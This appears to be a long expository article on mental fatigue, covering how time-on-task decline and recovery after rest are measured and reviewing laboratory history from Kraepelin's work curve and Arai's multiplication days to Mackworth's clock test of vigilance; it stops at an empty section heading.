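# Time-on-task decline and recovery as behavioural signs of mental fatigue

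## What mental fatigue means and how it is measured

Mental fatigue is a reversible state, caused by sustained mental work, that lowers a person's performance, willingness to continue, or both. Psychologists have studied it since the 1890s, mostly through two changes in behaviour. Performance tends to worsen the longer someone works without a break, which researchers call the time-on-task effect, and it tends to improve again once the work stops, which they call recovery. Both matter in jobs that involve watching for rare events over long periods, such as baggage screening and lifeguarding.

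A lifeguard may watch a pool for up to 60 minutes without a break. Sharpe, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *An expert-novice comparison of lifeguard specific vigilance performance*, simulated that hour with an animated pool in which, every five minutes, one swimmer stopped swimming and slid under without splashing. Ten experienced lifeguards, ten novices and ten people with no training watched it. The experienced lifeguards caught the most drownings, but detection also depended heavily on how long the watch had lasted. Sharpe and Smith (2024), in *Influence of Vigilance Performance on Lifeguard Gaze Behaviour*, found a gradual decline at every level of experience. The simulation had no breaks, so the evidence on rest has to come from other jobs. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* (2022), a review of controllers' work schedules, cites two studies in which attention improved after a break,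 though only for about the first half-hour back at work. Lifeguards may therefore become more likely to miss a drowning as the hour goes on and, if they recover as controllers do, improve for a while after a rest.

### Three things that go by one name

"Fatigue" in that story could mean the guard's tired feeling, the missed swimmer, or whatever change in the guard explains both. *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* (2026) points out that the field has no standard terms to distinguish these. As a result, researchers who measure different ones can seem to disagree when they do not.

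Researchers have to ask people how fatigued they feel. Usually a person marks a point on a line that runs from no fatigue to the worst possible fatigue. A research summary on the news service Newswise compares this feeling to pain, a symptom that only self-report can measure.

Some researchers prefer a separate word, fatigability, for the fall in performance. Skau, Sundberg and Kuhn (2021), in *A Proposal for a Unifying Set of Definitions of Fatigue*, define it as a decrease in performance, relative to a reference value, over a given time on a task. By this definition, a person whose scores hold steady shows no fatigability, however drained they feel.

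Researchers disagree about what state underlies mental fatigue. *Fatigue and Human Performance* (Behrens, Gube and colleagues, 2022) defines fatigue as a condition of mind and body marked by worse performance, a stronger perception of fatigue, or both, but this doesn't specify what the condition consists of. *Hybrid framework of fatigue* (Borghetti, Curley and colleagues, 2024) describes several possible explanations. Resource theories hold that work drains a limited stock that attention draws on, though critics reply that nobody has specified what the stock is. In the compensatory control model, people who notice their performance slipping can either put in more effort, which causes strain, or accept a lower standard. A third account attributes fatigue to microlapses, which are gaps in processing that last tens of milliseconds and become more frequent as work goes on. The compensatory model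 matters most for measurement because it implies that a tired person can keep up normal scores for some time.

People often feel more tired as their performance drops. In *A novel protocol to induce mental fatigue* (Hassan, Jones and Buckingham, 2023), participants' fatigue ratings rose and their scores fell over a long set of cognitive tasks. But people can also feel tired without doing worse. In *Exploring associations of perceived mental fatigue and perceived energy with gait characteristics* (2026), participants spent 40 minutes on the n-back, a memory task in which they judge whether each item matches the one shown n steps earlier. They reported more fatigue and less energy afterwards, yet their reactions had become faster during the task and their accuracy had improved on the harder version. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020) reports something similar for airport staff, who searched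 simulated X-ray images of bags for an hour with no drop in performance. Ten-minute breaks reduced their distress but did not change their performance.

Performance can also decline without a greater rise in felt fatigue. *Mental fatigue impairs endurance performance in a time-to-exhaustion handgrip task* (2025) reports impaired endurance on a handgrip test after a Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Yet felt fatigue rose about as much in the control group, which had watched a documentary, so the ratings did not capture whatever reduced endurance.

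A hidden state is harder to demonstrate because researchers know it only through its effects. The closest example comes from *Mental fatigue and sleep restriction effects on perceptual-cognitive performance* (Barbosa, de Lima-Junior and colleagues, 2025). Fourteen young beach volleyball players did a Stroop task for 55 minutes on average. Their accuracy barely changed (94.2% before, 93.7% after), and neither did their speed. But when they then had to hit lights that imitated a block at the net, they took 711 milliseconds on average, compared with 631 after a documentary, so the task had effects that were not reflected in the Stroop scores. The players' fatigue ratings also rose from 22 to 84 on a 100-millimetre line. This rise deserves little weight because each player had to keep working until he or she had twice given a rating of at least 70, which more or less guaranteed a high final rating.

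Researchers would need a bodily marker to detect mental fatigue that changed neither ratings nor test scores. Holgado, Sanabria and Place (2026) mention one possible marker in *Do All Paths Lead to Mental Fatigue*, a rise in the neurotransmitter glutamate after a day of demanding mental work. They also warn that researchers tend to interpret a bodily change as a sign of whichever feeling they asked about.

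### Other causes of a falling curve

A steady drop in a person's scores over an hour may reflect fatigue, but it may also mean that the later items were harder. Sharpe and colleagues' lifeguard simulation, for example, used the same drowning locations and timings in all nine videos. If the swimmer who sank at minute 50 was in a corner that was hard to see, late scores would fall for everyone, rested or not. Boredom, sleepiness and the time of day can also lower scores as the hour goes on.

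Practice can offset the effects of fatigue. People get quicker at almost any laboratory task during the first session, and a task that took effort at the start can become nearly automatic. A flat performance curve may therefore hide fatigue, which is how *Exploring associations* explains its faster reactions. People who know the end is near also tend to make a last effort, called an end spurt, which improves performance in the final stretch.

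| Influence | Effect on the curve | Usual control |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Raises it | Training sessions or several baselines before the real test |
| Harder items late on | Lowers it | Random order of items |
| Boredom, low motivation | Lowers it | Separate ratings for each, a reward, an engaging control activity |
| Sleepiness | Lowers it | Sleepiness ratings, monitoring of sleep, no caffeine beforehand |
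| Time of day | Either way | The same hours for every session |
| End spurt | Raises the last part | No warning of when the task will stop |

Boredom is hard to separate from mental fatigue because it may be part of what people mean by fatigue. Holgado and colleagues had volunteers continue a memory task until their performance fell below a threshold they did not know about. Some failed after 9 minutes and others after 120. When the volunteers traced how they had felt over the task, boredom was more prominent than any other feeling, including mental fatigue. The researchers conclude that studies that ask only about fatigue will find fatigue, and note that different laboratories have used the same Stroop task to study boredom, mind-wandering and fatigue. Their criticism is strong against experiments that use a single rating scale, but weaker against those that also measure the rival feelings.

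Bach, Brandstetter and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Comparison of Experimental Methods to Induce Mental Fatigue*, with most of the controls in the table. Thirty people came to the laboratory on five days, the first for practice. On the other days, in random order, they did a 16-minute or a 32-minute version of a demanding double task, did a 32-minute n-back, or watched a documentary of their own choice. The researchers set the speed of the double task to each person's ability, scheduled morning types earlier and evening types later, and promised a €10 reward for a performance in the top tenth. Everyone rated their fatigue, boredom, motivation and sleepiness before and after.

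The 16-minute task raised felt fatigue by 19 points more than the documentary did, on a 100-point scale, without a reliable extra rise in boredom. Length increased boredom even when the work was hard, with the two longer tasks raising it by over 30 points more than the documentary did.

The reaction times show why the control session is useful. After the 16-minute task, people took 261 milliseconds to respond on a simple test, up from 236. After the documentary, they took 242, up from 233. More than a third of the raw slowing also appeared in people who had only watched a film, and the remaining difference was not statistically reliable. Bach and colleagues nonetheless describe the short task as producing a significant loss of speed. That is true when comparing scores before and after the task, but doubtful when comparing the task with the control. The two longer tasks did slow people more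 than the film.

### Baseline, work, break, retest

In most experiments on recovery, researchers take a baseline measurement, have the person work continuously, allow a break, and then test again. O'Brien, Mullen and Dobbin (2026) followed this plan in *The effects of active recovery and meditation on perceived fatigue, cognitive function* with twelve young adults, who did a 30-minute Stroop task and then spent 15 minutes cycling gently, meditating or sitting quietly. In the short speed test, participants saw 25 circles and pressed a key for green ones but not for red ones.

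| | Baseline | After 30 min of work | After 15 min of rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time (ms) | 309 | 350 | 317 |
| Felt mental fatigue (0–100) | 25 | 51 | 27 |
| n-back accuracy | 87.5% | 87.1% | 92.0% |

Researchers calculate several quantities from data like these. The level is the average over a period, here 309 milliseconds at baseline. The slope is the change per unit of working time. Here it is 41 milliseconds in half an hour, or about 1.4 a minute if the slowing was steady, which two measurements are not enough to show. The size of recovery is the share of the slowing that rest reverses, here 33 of the 41 milliseconds, or about 80%. Measuring the speed of recovery takes more than one retest. A single test at 15 minutes shows that most of the recovery happened within that time, but it might have taken only three minutes.

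Variability in response times is easy to overlook and can be more informative than the average. Borghetti and colleagues describe a simple reaction task in which responses slower than 500 milliseconds, a common definition of a lapse, rose from 1% early on to more than 5% by the end. The typical response time can stay nearly the same while the slowest responses, the ones that cause accidents, become several times more common.

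Researchers can measure fatigue from scores on the work itself or from a separate short test given before and after it. Scores on the work show how performance changes minute by minute, but they combine the effects of fatigue with those of learning the task. A separate test, as in O'Brien and colleagues' study, gives only a few data points and detects only the fatigue that carries over from one task to another.

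O'Brien and colleagues had no session in which people took the tests without doing the Stroop task, and none in which people kept working instead of resting. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the different kinds of rest from the passage of time. Practice could also account for some of the apparent recovery, because people were taking the tests for the third time in a session when they were tested after resting. The rise in n-back accuracy above its starting level looks like a practice effect. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* (Schumann, Steinborn and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual remedy, in which people in one condition work for 20 to 40 minutes without a break, people in another do the same work with breaks of 1 to 5 minutes, and researchers check whether performance in the two conditions diverges over time.

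Performance does not always recover after a break. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* (2023), people watched for targets through three ten-minute blocks, took a break, and then did a fourth block. In the fourth block, their sensitivity (how well they told targets from non-targets) was still below its first-block level and not measurably better than just before the break.

### Sleepiness and fatigue from work

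Sleepiness is the pressure to sleep. It grows with hours awake and varies with the time of day, whatever the person has been doing, whereas mental fatigue depends on the work they have done. Both can slow reactions, so telling them apart requires an experiment that changes one while holding the other constant.

Rivas-Vidal, Calvo Cordoba and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction*, measured mental fatigue and drowsiness separately in firefighters, police officers and soldiers. Forty people did easy and hard versions of the same tasks on different days. Another 27 did one version twice, once shortly before their normal bedtime and again after only two hours of sleep. Hard tasks raised the fatigue score (from 0.38 to 0.44 on the n-back, on a scale from 0 to 1) and lowered drowsiness (from 0.44 to 0.19), presumably because the easy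 versions did less to keep people awake. Short sleep raised drowsiness on the same task from 0.30 to 0.43 but barely changed the fatigue score.

The result for drowsiness looks solid, but the result for fatigue is weaker than it seems. Rivas-Vidal and colleagues built the fatigue score from six ratings of workload and three of sleepiness instead of asking about fatigue directly, and a harder task will raise workload ratings almost by definition. Performance didn't identify the sleepy group either. On a simulated cockpit task, people steered more accurately after their two hours of sleep than before it, and they handled 90% of radio messages correctly, up from 80%. They had already done the task once, and practice may well have outweighed the lost sleep.

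Bach and colleagues separate fatigue from sleepiness more cleanly. Their 16-minute task raised felt fatigue well above the control without raising sleepiness above it. However, they told participants in the question that fatigue differs from sleepiness, so the ratings may partly reflect that instruction.

Barbosa and colleagues tested the two causes separately and together in the same 14 volleyball players. The players slept half their usual time (losing about 3 hours 20 minutes), did the Stroop task, or did both. On a test that involved running to lights in the sand, short sleep slowed them more than mental work did (1,874 milliseconds against 1,806, with 1,727 in the control). On the blocking test, which needed only the hands, mental work slowed them slightly more (711 against 691, with 631 in the control). With 14 players, the 20-millisecond gap is weak evidence that each cause has its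 own pattern of effects. It is clearer that each cause slowed the players on both tests, so a coach could not have identified the cause from a slow reaction alone.

Missed signals and uneven timing also follow both hard mental work and a short night, and a dull task can produce them in someone who is neither overworked nor short of sleep. Since they first drew work curves in the 1890s, experimenters have been trying to determine which behavioural signs are specific to fatigue and which it shares with sleep loss and dull tasks.

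## Long mental work in the laboratory, 1896 to 1945

### The work curve

The German psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin studied mental work by having subjects add pair after pair of single digits as fast as they could. He counted how many sums they finished in each short period. Plotting those counts against time gives the work curve.

Psychologists still use the test. *Effect of the Neurofeedback-EEG Training During Physical Exercise* (2020) describes a version for swimmers that divides an hour of adding into twenty periods of three minutes. The score for the first period indicates how much experience a person already has with adding. Comparing the average of the first four periods with that of the last four shows whether output rose or fell over the hour.

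Kraepelin's school explained the shape of the curve by several influences acting together. Practice speeds up the adding, and the gain outlasts a rest. Fatigue slows the adding and goes away with rest. People also warm up to the task and lose that readiness during a pause. They make spurts of extra effort at the start, near the end, or after a disturbance. Kraepelin attributed the smaller ups and downs in the curve to short-term fatigue and changes in effort, according to Steinborn (2016).

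A rest helps to separate the effects of practice and fatigue. Suppose someone finishes 180 sums in the first three minutes and 180 again half an hour later. Perhaps nothing changed, or perhaps practice added 20 sums and fatigue took 20 away. If the person then rests and finishes 200, the second explanation looks right, because the rest removed the fatigue but left the gain from practice. The estimate is rough because a long rest also undoes the warming-up, so the first minutes back may be slow and make the fatigue look smaller than it was.

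Researchers therefore made recovery part of the method early on. In 1896 Kraepelin and W. H. R. Rivers, an English doctor, published a study of fatigue and recovery. Later experiments began to measure how fast recovery happens. Kano (1980), in *Pioneering Studies on the Human Work and Fatigue in the 1920's*, reviews the early Japanese research and mentions experiments from the 1930s in which the first five to ten minutes of a rest restored more than half of what had been lost during work, and each further minute restored much less.

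The weakness of Kraepelin's scheme is that different mixtures of its several influences can produce the same curve. *Differential effects of prolonged work on performance measures in self-paced speed tests* (2010) notes that practice affects performance most early in a session of adding, whereas fatigue may matter most towards the end. People also differ a great deal. Kano describes a study from the 1920s in which schoolchildren added for five minutes at a time, with 25-minute gaps, over seven hours. The experimenter found twelve shapes of curve and no common pattern.

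### Arai's days of multiplication

Tsuru Arai, a Japanese doctoral student at Columbia University, thought the Kraepelin school's sessions of 30 to 60 minutes were too short to produce real fatigue, and its one-digit sums too easy. She instead multiplied pairs of four-digit numbers in her head all day for four consecutive days. She was the only subject because, according to Kano, she could hardly ask anyone else to do it. Kano gives the working day as twelve hours without rest or food, while Wikiwand's *Tsuruko Haraguchi* (her married name) gives up to eleven hours, with pauses to eat.

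Arai also wanted to measure the work itself, so she recorded how long each multiplication took. Other researchers often inferred mental fatigue from an indirect sign, such as how far apart two points on the skin had to be before a person felt them as two.

Arai's quickest answer took 4 minutes 10 seconds and her slowest 17 minutes 10 seconds. These are single problems, so the fourfold difference overstates how much she slowed down. Kano's graph of the fourth day, which averages the times for each group of five problems, is a better guide. The average rose in an almost straight line until about the fortieth problem and then levelled off. After more than ten hours she was so tired that she found it hard to go on. The individual times also became erratic, starting around the twentieth problem according to one passage in Kano and the thirtieth according to another. He thinks Arai did not notice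 that her times had become erratic.

Kano chose the fourth day because its data were the tidiest, so the other three probably look less regular. Arai had also been awake longer with every problem she solved, and if Kano is right about the meals, she was hungrier too. Her curve shows that a very long day of hard mental work slows a person down, but not how much of the slowing came from the work.

Arai tested whether the fatigue spread to other mental work by timing her recall of the English equivalents of German words before and after the multiplication. DeBakcsy (2023) reports in *Tsuruko Haraguchi* that fatigue sometimes carried over to this second task and sometimes did not. She also recorded her temperature and heart rate, and in 1910 and 1911 she collected data from 27 other people. Because she repeated the long day four times, each morning's first problems could be used to test how far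 a night's rest had restored her.

In *A re-performance and re-interpretation of the Arai experiment in mental fatigue* (1945), Huxtable, White and McCartor repeated the experiment with three subjects and proposed a new interpretation of it. The experiment needed repeating because Arai had designed it, timed it and served as its only subject, and she presumably expected to get slower. Three subjects are still too few to establish how much a typical person slows down.

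### Thorndike on ability and the wish to work

Arai's 1912 thesis, *Mental Fatigue*, has separate chapters on the feeling of fatigue and the efficiency of mental work. Her supervisor, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, made this distinction central to his own view and concluded that long mental work reduces the wish to go on much more than it reduces the ability to do so.

Thorndike had doubted for some time that mental work caused large losses of ability. In 1900 he gave schoolchildren tasks such as multiplication, testing one group early in the school day and a different group late in it so that practice could not raise the later scores. The late group did about as well as the early one. But a school day includes breaks and changes of subject, so the result is weak evidence about many hours of unbroken work.

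By 1914 Thorndike was pairing the work curve with a "curve of satisfyingness", which describes how bearable a person finds the work as time passes. He thought this second curve could fall steadily while output hardly changed. He also disliked the idea that work drains a store of mental energy. Someone who adds figures for hours is going without movement, company, food and sleep, and Thorndike thought the work becomes harder to bear largely because the desire for these things grows.

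Arai's experiment partly supports him. After ten hours she could still multiply four-digit numbers in her head, which few people can do even when fresh. But she had slowed down, though it would be hard to find a more willing subject. Her ability may have fallen, or she may have been trying less hard without intending to. Output alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because it shows only the ability that a person is willing to use. Later experimenters used a better test, offering a reward late in a long session. If speed returns at once, the person had not lost the ability.

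### Bills's blocks

Kano thinks the unevenness of Arai's times matters as much as the slowing, and he credits the Japanese psychologist Chiwa with first treating unevenness as a sign of fatigue. In 1917 Chiwa had seven university students add sets of four digits for an hour and recorded the time for each sum. For the first 40 to 45 minutes the students got faster and their times varied less. After that they slowed down and their times varied more. Kraepelin's scoring cannot show this variation, because a count of 60 sums in a period might come from 60 evenly paced answers or from 59 quick ones and one very slow one.

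Arthur Bills, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, gave people long runs of similar mental tasks to study the stalls in their responses. He called any response that took more than twice the person's own average a "block". *Investigating the role of attentional effort in the efficacy of goal-setting* (2025) credits Bills with introducing the concept and finding that blocks become more frequent as work goes on.

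According to *"Blanks" in Mind Occur Several Times a Minute*, a newspaper report of the Chicago experiments, people stopped involuntarily for a couple of seconds several times a minute. When they were tired, they stopped perhaps eight or ten times a minute, and the stops could last twice as long. They did not lose track of what was going on, but they could not continue with the task.

Bills believed that blocks were brief, involuntary rests that kept fatigue from building up. He thought this might explain why continuous mental work impairs people much less than continuous muscular work does. It would also explain Thorndike's observation that output holds up well during long mental work.

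Later researchers disagreed about whether Bills was right that blocks serve as rests. Bertelson and Joffe found that responses became slower and less accurate before a block and improved after it, as one would expect if the block were a rest. The decline before the block is stronger evidence than the improvement after it, because almost any response that follows an unusually slow one will be quicker. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent thought instead that during a block the person's attention had moved to something other than the task. Borghetti and colleagues object that enforced rests do not explain the general slowing and instability seen in long laboratory tasks. It is hard to see why people would decline at all if the rests worked as well as Bills supposed.

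Blocks were an early version of what psychologists now call lapses. In both cases, researchers take the slowest responses to be moments when the person was not really doing the task. The usual limit for a lapse is 500 milliseconds for everyone, whereas Bills's limit for a block depended on the person's own average. If everyone's responses became 30% slower, more of them would count as lapses even if nobody stalled, but the number of blocks would stay the same because Bills's limit would also rise by 30%. His measure is therefore better at distinguishing stalls from general slowing, though it can miss a real stall in someone who has become slow overall.

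### Muscio's objection and what a test would need

In 1921 Bernard Muscio, an Australian psychologist who worked on industrial fatigue, asked whether a test of fatigue was possible. He argued that validating one requires an agreed meaning for "fatigue" and some way of knowing, without using the test, that a person is more fatigued at one time than at another. Muscio thought psychologists had neither, and recommended that they drop the word from scientific discussion and give up looking for a test.

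His second requirement is harder to meet. If scores on an adding test fall after two hours of work, the experimenter may say that the test has detected fatigue. If the scores stay level, he cannot tell whether there was no fatigue or the test was too crude to detect it.

The Oxford psychologist May Smith, in *A Contribution to the Study of Fatigue* (1916), had already tried to avoid this difficulty. She suspected that two hours of sums produced too little fatigue for existing tests to detect, so she first tired herself by sleeping only one and a half, three and a half and five and a half hours on three successive nights. In her test, a machine moved a paper tape of small circles past a window at nearly six circles a second, and she had to mark each one with a pen. Her supervisor, McDougall, gave her the idea that the task should be exciting. The Kraepelin school tried to keep interest low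 and constant, but nobody could tell how low it was, and boredom or the thought of nearing the end could change it. A task that always demands full effort should keep interest steadier.

Smith, the only subject, took the test about five days a week for over three years. She normally made 70 to 90 errors. After the third short night she made 53, the fewest she had ever made. Once she was catching up on sleep, her errors rose to around 200. In repeated experiments she was back to normal only by about the sixteenth day. On a day when she made 202 errors, she wrote before seeing the score that she was "quite sure" she was in good form.

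Smith's experiments concern lost sleep, so they provide little evidence about fatigue from work. The strange pattern of early improvement and late decline came from one person and needs to be confirmed in others. But her method is an example of what Muscio was asking for. She knew from the clock how much sleep she had lost, independently of the test, and she knew from months of records how much her scores varied on ordinary days. She thought it useless to blame fatigue for a change after work without such records.

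A sound starting level matters just as much, because a before-and-after test can miss fatigue in someone who is already exhausted when it begins. Kano re-examined a 1920s study of girls aged 13 to 18 who worked eleven-hour shifts in a hot, noisy Japanese spinning mill. Their reactions were not clearly slower after a shift than before it. Kano then compared the girls with later figures for the general population. Even before work, nearly all their simple reactions were slower than the average for people in their late fifties, and when they had to choose between two responses they were about as slow as that age group. He suspects that they were chronically run down. The two sets of figures come from different periods and perhaps different equipment, so the comparison is only suggestive.

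Finan, Finan and Hartson (1949) offer a partial answer to Muscio in *A Review of Representative Tests Used for the Quantitative Measurements of Behavior-Decrement*, a survey of over 500 publications for the US Air Force. They consider a test valid if its scores change in step with the condition under study. A test for the effects of altitude, for example, should give different scores at different heights. Experimenters can treat hours of work in the same way, and can also check that scores return to normal after rest and stay level in people who have not worked. This avoids having to agree on what fatigue is, but some of the difficulty remains, because a given height has the same air pressure for everyone, whereas the same three hours of work may exhaust one person and hardly affect another.

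Finan and colleagues found no single index of general performance. The signs they considered promising included uneven responses, blocking, disrupted timing and the omission of parts of a complex task, which they took as evidence that a person had lowered their standards. In one study they cite, people operated a flight trainer for five hours. Their performance did not get steadily worse, but they had more good and bad patches.

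## Mackworth's clock test and the first experiments with interruptions, 1943 to 1960

Kraepelin's subjects did addition and Arai did multiplication without pause. Wartime radar operators' performance still fell within half an hour, even though they had almost nothing to do.

During the Second World War, British aircraft flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, with an operator on board watching a radar screen for the small blip of a German submarine. Any submarine the operator missed was free to attack Allied shipping. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the alertness of tank crews, describes operators who were well trained and had every reason to try hard, yet noticed fewer blips the longer they watched.

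The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Mackworth set out to find the best length for an operator's shift. American radar crews had similar trouble. Adams's *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* (1963) recounts that investigators first checked the equipment and suspected the operators only once they were sure it worked. Lindsley and his associates then reproduced the missed signals in the laboratory in 1944.

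### The clock test

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a plain white face and a six-inch pointer. The pointer moved round the face like the hand of a clock, jumping once every second. At rare intervals it made a jump of double length, and the watcher had to press a key. Mackworth left each person alone in the room, as an operator would be on patrol.

Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about twelve double jumps per half-hour, while Shalev gives twelve in 20 minutes. Both could be right if the twelve signals came within 20 minutes and none came in the next ten. Broadbent (1958) notes in *Perception and Communication* that some gaps between signals were much longer than others. At twelve per half-hour, one jump in 150 was a signal.

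In the basic version, people watched for two hours, and Mackworth found that they did considerably better in the first half-hour than in any of the other three. Detections fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes and declined more slowly after that. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, reprints curves from three early experiments in different laboratories. One starts near 85% of signals detected and ends near 75%, and the other two start at around 70% and end slightly above 50%.

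Each half-hour had twelve signals, so a 10 percent loss means each person missed about one more signal than before. The loss therefore shows up in a group's average but would be hard to see in any one watcher.

Half-hour totals also don't show how quickly the loss develops. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 experiments with simple visual signals and concluded that the loss of attention was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. He complained that averaging over 10 to 30 minutes had concealed the steepest part of the curve. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites his later estimate that at least half of the final loss occurs within the first 15 minutes.

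Mackworth found the same early drop with a simulated radar screen and with a listening test in which people had to report occasional tones that lasted longer than the rest. The RAF's records of real submarine detections, sorted by how long the operator had been on watch, showed a similar fall. The records include only the submarines that someone found, so they are a rough check, but they make it unlikely that the drop was peculiar to the clock test.

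The decline varied with the watcher and the signal. Watchers who made few mistakes at the start declined little, while those who began badly got worse after half an hour. On the radar test, performance fell only slightly when the echo was bright but sharply when it was dim.

### What stopped the decline

Mackworth tried several ways to keep detection up over the two hours, including having two men alternate half-hours at the clock. Each man returned from his half-hour off at full efficiency. Since rested men caught the late signals, the decline could not be due to signals getting harder. But half an hour away from the clock relieves boredom as well as fatigue, so the experiment could not separate their effects or show how short a rest would be enough.

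Bergum and Lehr (1963), in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, had forty National Guard trainees watch a ring of lamps that lit up in turn and press a button whenever one failed to light. Twenty worked for 90 minutes without stopping, and their detections dropped after the first half-hour and stayed low. The other twenty left the booth for ten minutes after each half-hour, and their detections stayed almost constant. The pattern was the same whether signals came six or 24 times an hour.

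Mackworth kept other people at the clock for the full two hours but telephoned them after the first hour and asked them to do even better for the rest of the test. They returned to full efficiency, but the gain faded after about another half-hour. The message itself could not have rested their eyes, although looking away from the clock to answer the telephone might have done so briefly. Shalev adds that waiting for the call made performance worse overall. The men may therefore have improved partly because they were relieved to stop listening for it, if they guessed that only one call would come.

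Feedback worked for longer. When a loudspeaker announced "Yes, that's right" or "You missed one there" shortly after each signal, detection stayed level for the whole two hours, in the listening test as well. Broadbent treats feedback as a kind of motivation, like the telephone call. But the announcements also reminded people what a signal looked like and how often signals came, and they broke the silence, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered.

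Mackworth also gave some people benzedrine, an amphetamine, and their performance stayed level throughout. Dummy tablets had no effect, so the benefit did not come from believing they had taken a stimulant. This suggests that watchers without the drug were becoming less alert. It doesn't show that they were short of sleep, because a stimulant can help a bored person as well as a sleepy one, and the pressure to sleep doesn't increase much in half an hour.

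Urging people in advance to be vigilant did not help. Mackworth gave some watchers a second display, on which a pointer representing an aircraft crossed a map. He told them that the aircraft would enter a danger zone, and to be especially vigilant and expect more signals while it was there. Their performance declined just like that of people who had received no such instruction.

The telephone call was also an appeal to try harder, and it worked, most likely because a person spoke to the watcher during the watch itself. The psychologist D. C. Fraser found a similar effect by accident. He was using the clock test to study the angle of the display, did not get the usual decline, and guessed that his own presence in the room had prevented it. He then compared the two conditions directly, using a different task in which people looked for an unusually large circle, and they did much better with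 the experimenter present than without.

Bergum and Lehr likewise list supervision by an officer among the three most effective conditions they tried, along with rest periods and letting two watchers share the job of spotting signals. When pairs could chat about anything except the signals, their performance still declined and was not reliably better than that of people on their own. Bergum and Lehr concluded that motivation explains most of what happens on a watch. This fits well with the effect of supervision, but less well with Mackworth's danger zone, which gave people a reason to try and made no difference.

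People's performance may also have declined because they sat still. Whittenburg, Ross and Andrews tested this in 1956 by giving watchers two keys, one for the double jumps and one for the ordinary jumps. These watchers responded every second, but their performance declined as much as that of people who only watched.

### Short interruptions

Alternating half-hours takes two men to do the work of one. In 1958 Jenkins tested interruptions that took up much less working time. His subjects watched a clock-like device for double steps and pressed a button whenever a light flashed. One group worked without a pause, and as the watch went on they missed more double steps and responded more slowly to the lights. The other group had a 30-second interruption every five minutes, and both changes were much smaller.

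Those interruptions took up only about a tenth of the session. If watching tired people the way running does, it would be surprising for rests of a few seconds to help so much. But Jenkins's interruptions gave people a rest, broke up the monotony and divided a long watch into short stretches, and any of these could have kept performance up.

McCormack, also in 1958, varied the length of the interruption. He measured how long people took to respond to each signal during a watch of 40 to 50 minutes, and found that they slowed down as it went on. After an interruption at 40 minutes they responded faster, and the improvement was greater when the interruption was longer.

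This gives an early recovery curve for watching, comparable to the ones Japanese experimenters drew for other work in the 1930s. Longer interruptions helped more, which suggests that fatigue, boredom or some other state fades gradually once the person stops watching. If interruptions helped only because they were a novelty, their length should matter little. Experimenters have since studied much shorter breaks and changes of task in more detail.

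Reaction time gives more detail than counting detections, because each reported signal yields a number instead of a simple hit or miss. But a missed signal has no reaction time, so the moments when a watcher was paying least attention drop out of the average. This may be why Bergum and Lehr's rest periods greatly improved detection but had no reliable overall effect on speed.

### Mackworth's explanation

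Mackworth explained the decline through conditioning, the main theory of learning at the time. A dog that gets food whenever a light flashes soon salivates at the flash. If the food stops, the dog salivates less and less, which psychologists call extinction. Many psychologists thought that each unrewarded response adds to a state called inhibition, which suppresses the response and fades with rest. According to Teichner, Mackworth drew on the American psychologist Clark Hull's version of this idea.

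On this account the watcher's key-press is like the dog's salivation. He has learned to press at a double jump, but during two hours alone nobody rewards him for pressing, so the response weakens. The theory fits Mackworth's remedies rather well. Feedback takes the place of the food, and a rest lets the inhibition fade. The telephone call parallels what conditioning researchers called disinhibition, in which a sudden distraction can briefly bring back a response that a dog has stopped making.

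Broadbent accepted the resemblance but doubted that inhibition explained it. If pressing the key without reward weakened the response, people who saw more signals should decline faster, but people detect a larger share of signals when signals are frequent. One can repair the theory by supposing that the response to the ordinary jumps weakens instead. The watcher would check each ordinary jump without reward, and his loss of interest would spread to the double jumps, which look much the same.

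The repaired theory implies that performance should decline on tasks with a steady stream of non-signals but not on tasks without one. The clock and listening tests fit this prediction, as does a task of Broadbent's in which people watched twenty dials for a dangerous reading and did not get slower. But performance declined on Mackworth's radar test, which had no obvious stream of non-signals. Experimenters could also produce or remove a decline just by making the signal dimmer or brighter. In *Theories of vigilance* (1962), Frankmann and Adams judged that the inhibition theory had "too many weaknesses" to be adequate.

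### Exhaustion and the telephone call

The men were back to full efficiency after the telephone call, even though they had been at the clock for an hour and the call gave them no rest beyond the time it took to hear the message. This is hard to reconcile with the alternative view that watching uses up something only rest can restore, because the men still had whatever they needed to detect a double jump.

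The exhaustion account could still be right if the telephone call made tired men work harder for a while. This is plausible, since the effect wore off and people who notice their performance slipping can often make up for it with effort. But in that case the decline over the first hour reflected how much effort the men were making at least as much as what they were able to do. Thorndike had drawn the same distinction between ability and the wish to go on, and later experimenters tested it with a late reward, which is similar to the telephone call.

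Broadbent thought that the watcher's attention wandered, which was also how he had explained Bills's blocks. He argued that a person on watch turns for a second or so to a noise, an ache or a daydream, and does so more often as time passes. A double jump on the clock lasts less than a second, so the watcher can miss it during one of these lapses. The watcher should still notice a signal that stays in view for longer.

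Fraser's experiments support this. Performance declined as usual when each circle stayed on the screen for one second, but not when it stayed for more than two. Adams, however, ran a similar experiment in 1956 and found that longer or brighter signals improved performance overall without reliably changing the decline. Broadbent suspected that Adams had missed the effect because he compared different groups of people, and individuals vary a great deal in how much they decline. Performance also declined in Mackworth's radar test, even though the echo lasted four seconds. Broadbent replied that people had to search the whole screen and could look at any one part of it for only some of that time.

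His theory is less definite about signals that last indefinitely. If people lapse more often, they should on average take longer to notice a dial that has moved into the danger range. In his own experiment they did not. He had to suppose they were quicker than usual between lapses, which is possible but makes the theory hard to disprove.

Adams preferred an arousal theory, in which the brain needs changing stimulation to stay alert and a monotonous watch provides too little of it. This explains the effects of the telephone call and the benzedrine, but it is harder to reconcile with the results from Whittenburg's two-key watchers, since pressing a key every second should have kept them stimulated. Adams admitted that the theory did not specify how much stimulation people need, or of what kind.

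### The missing count of false reports

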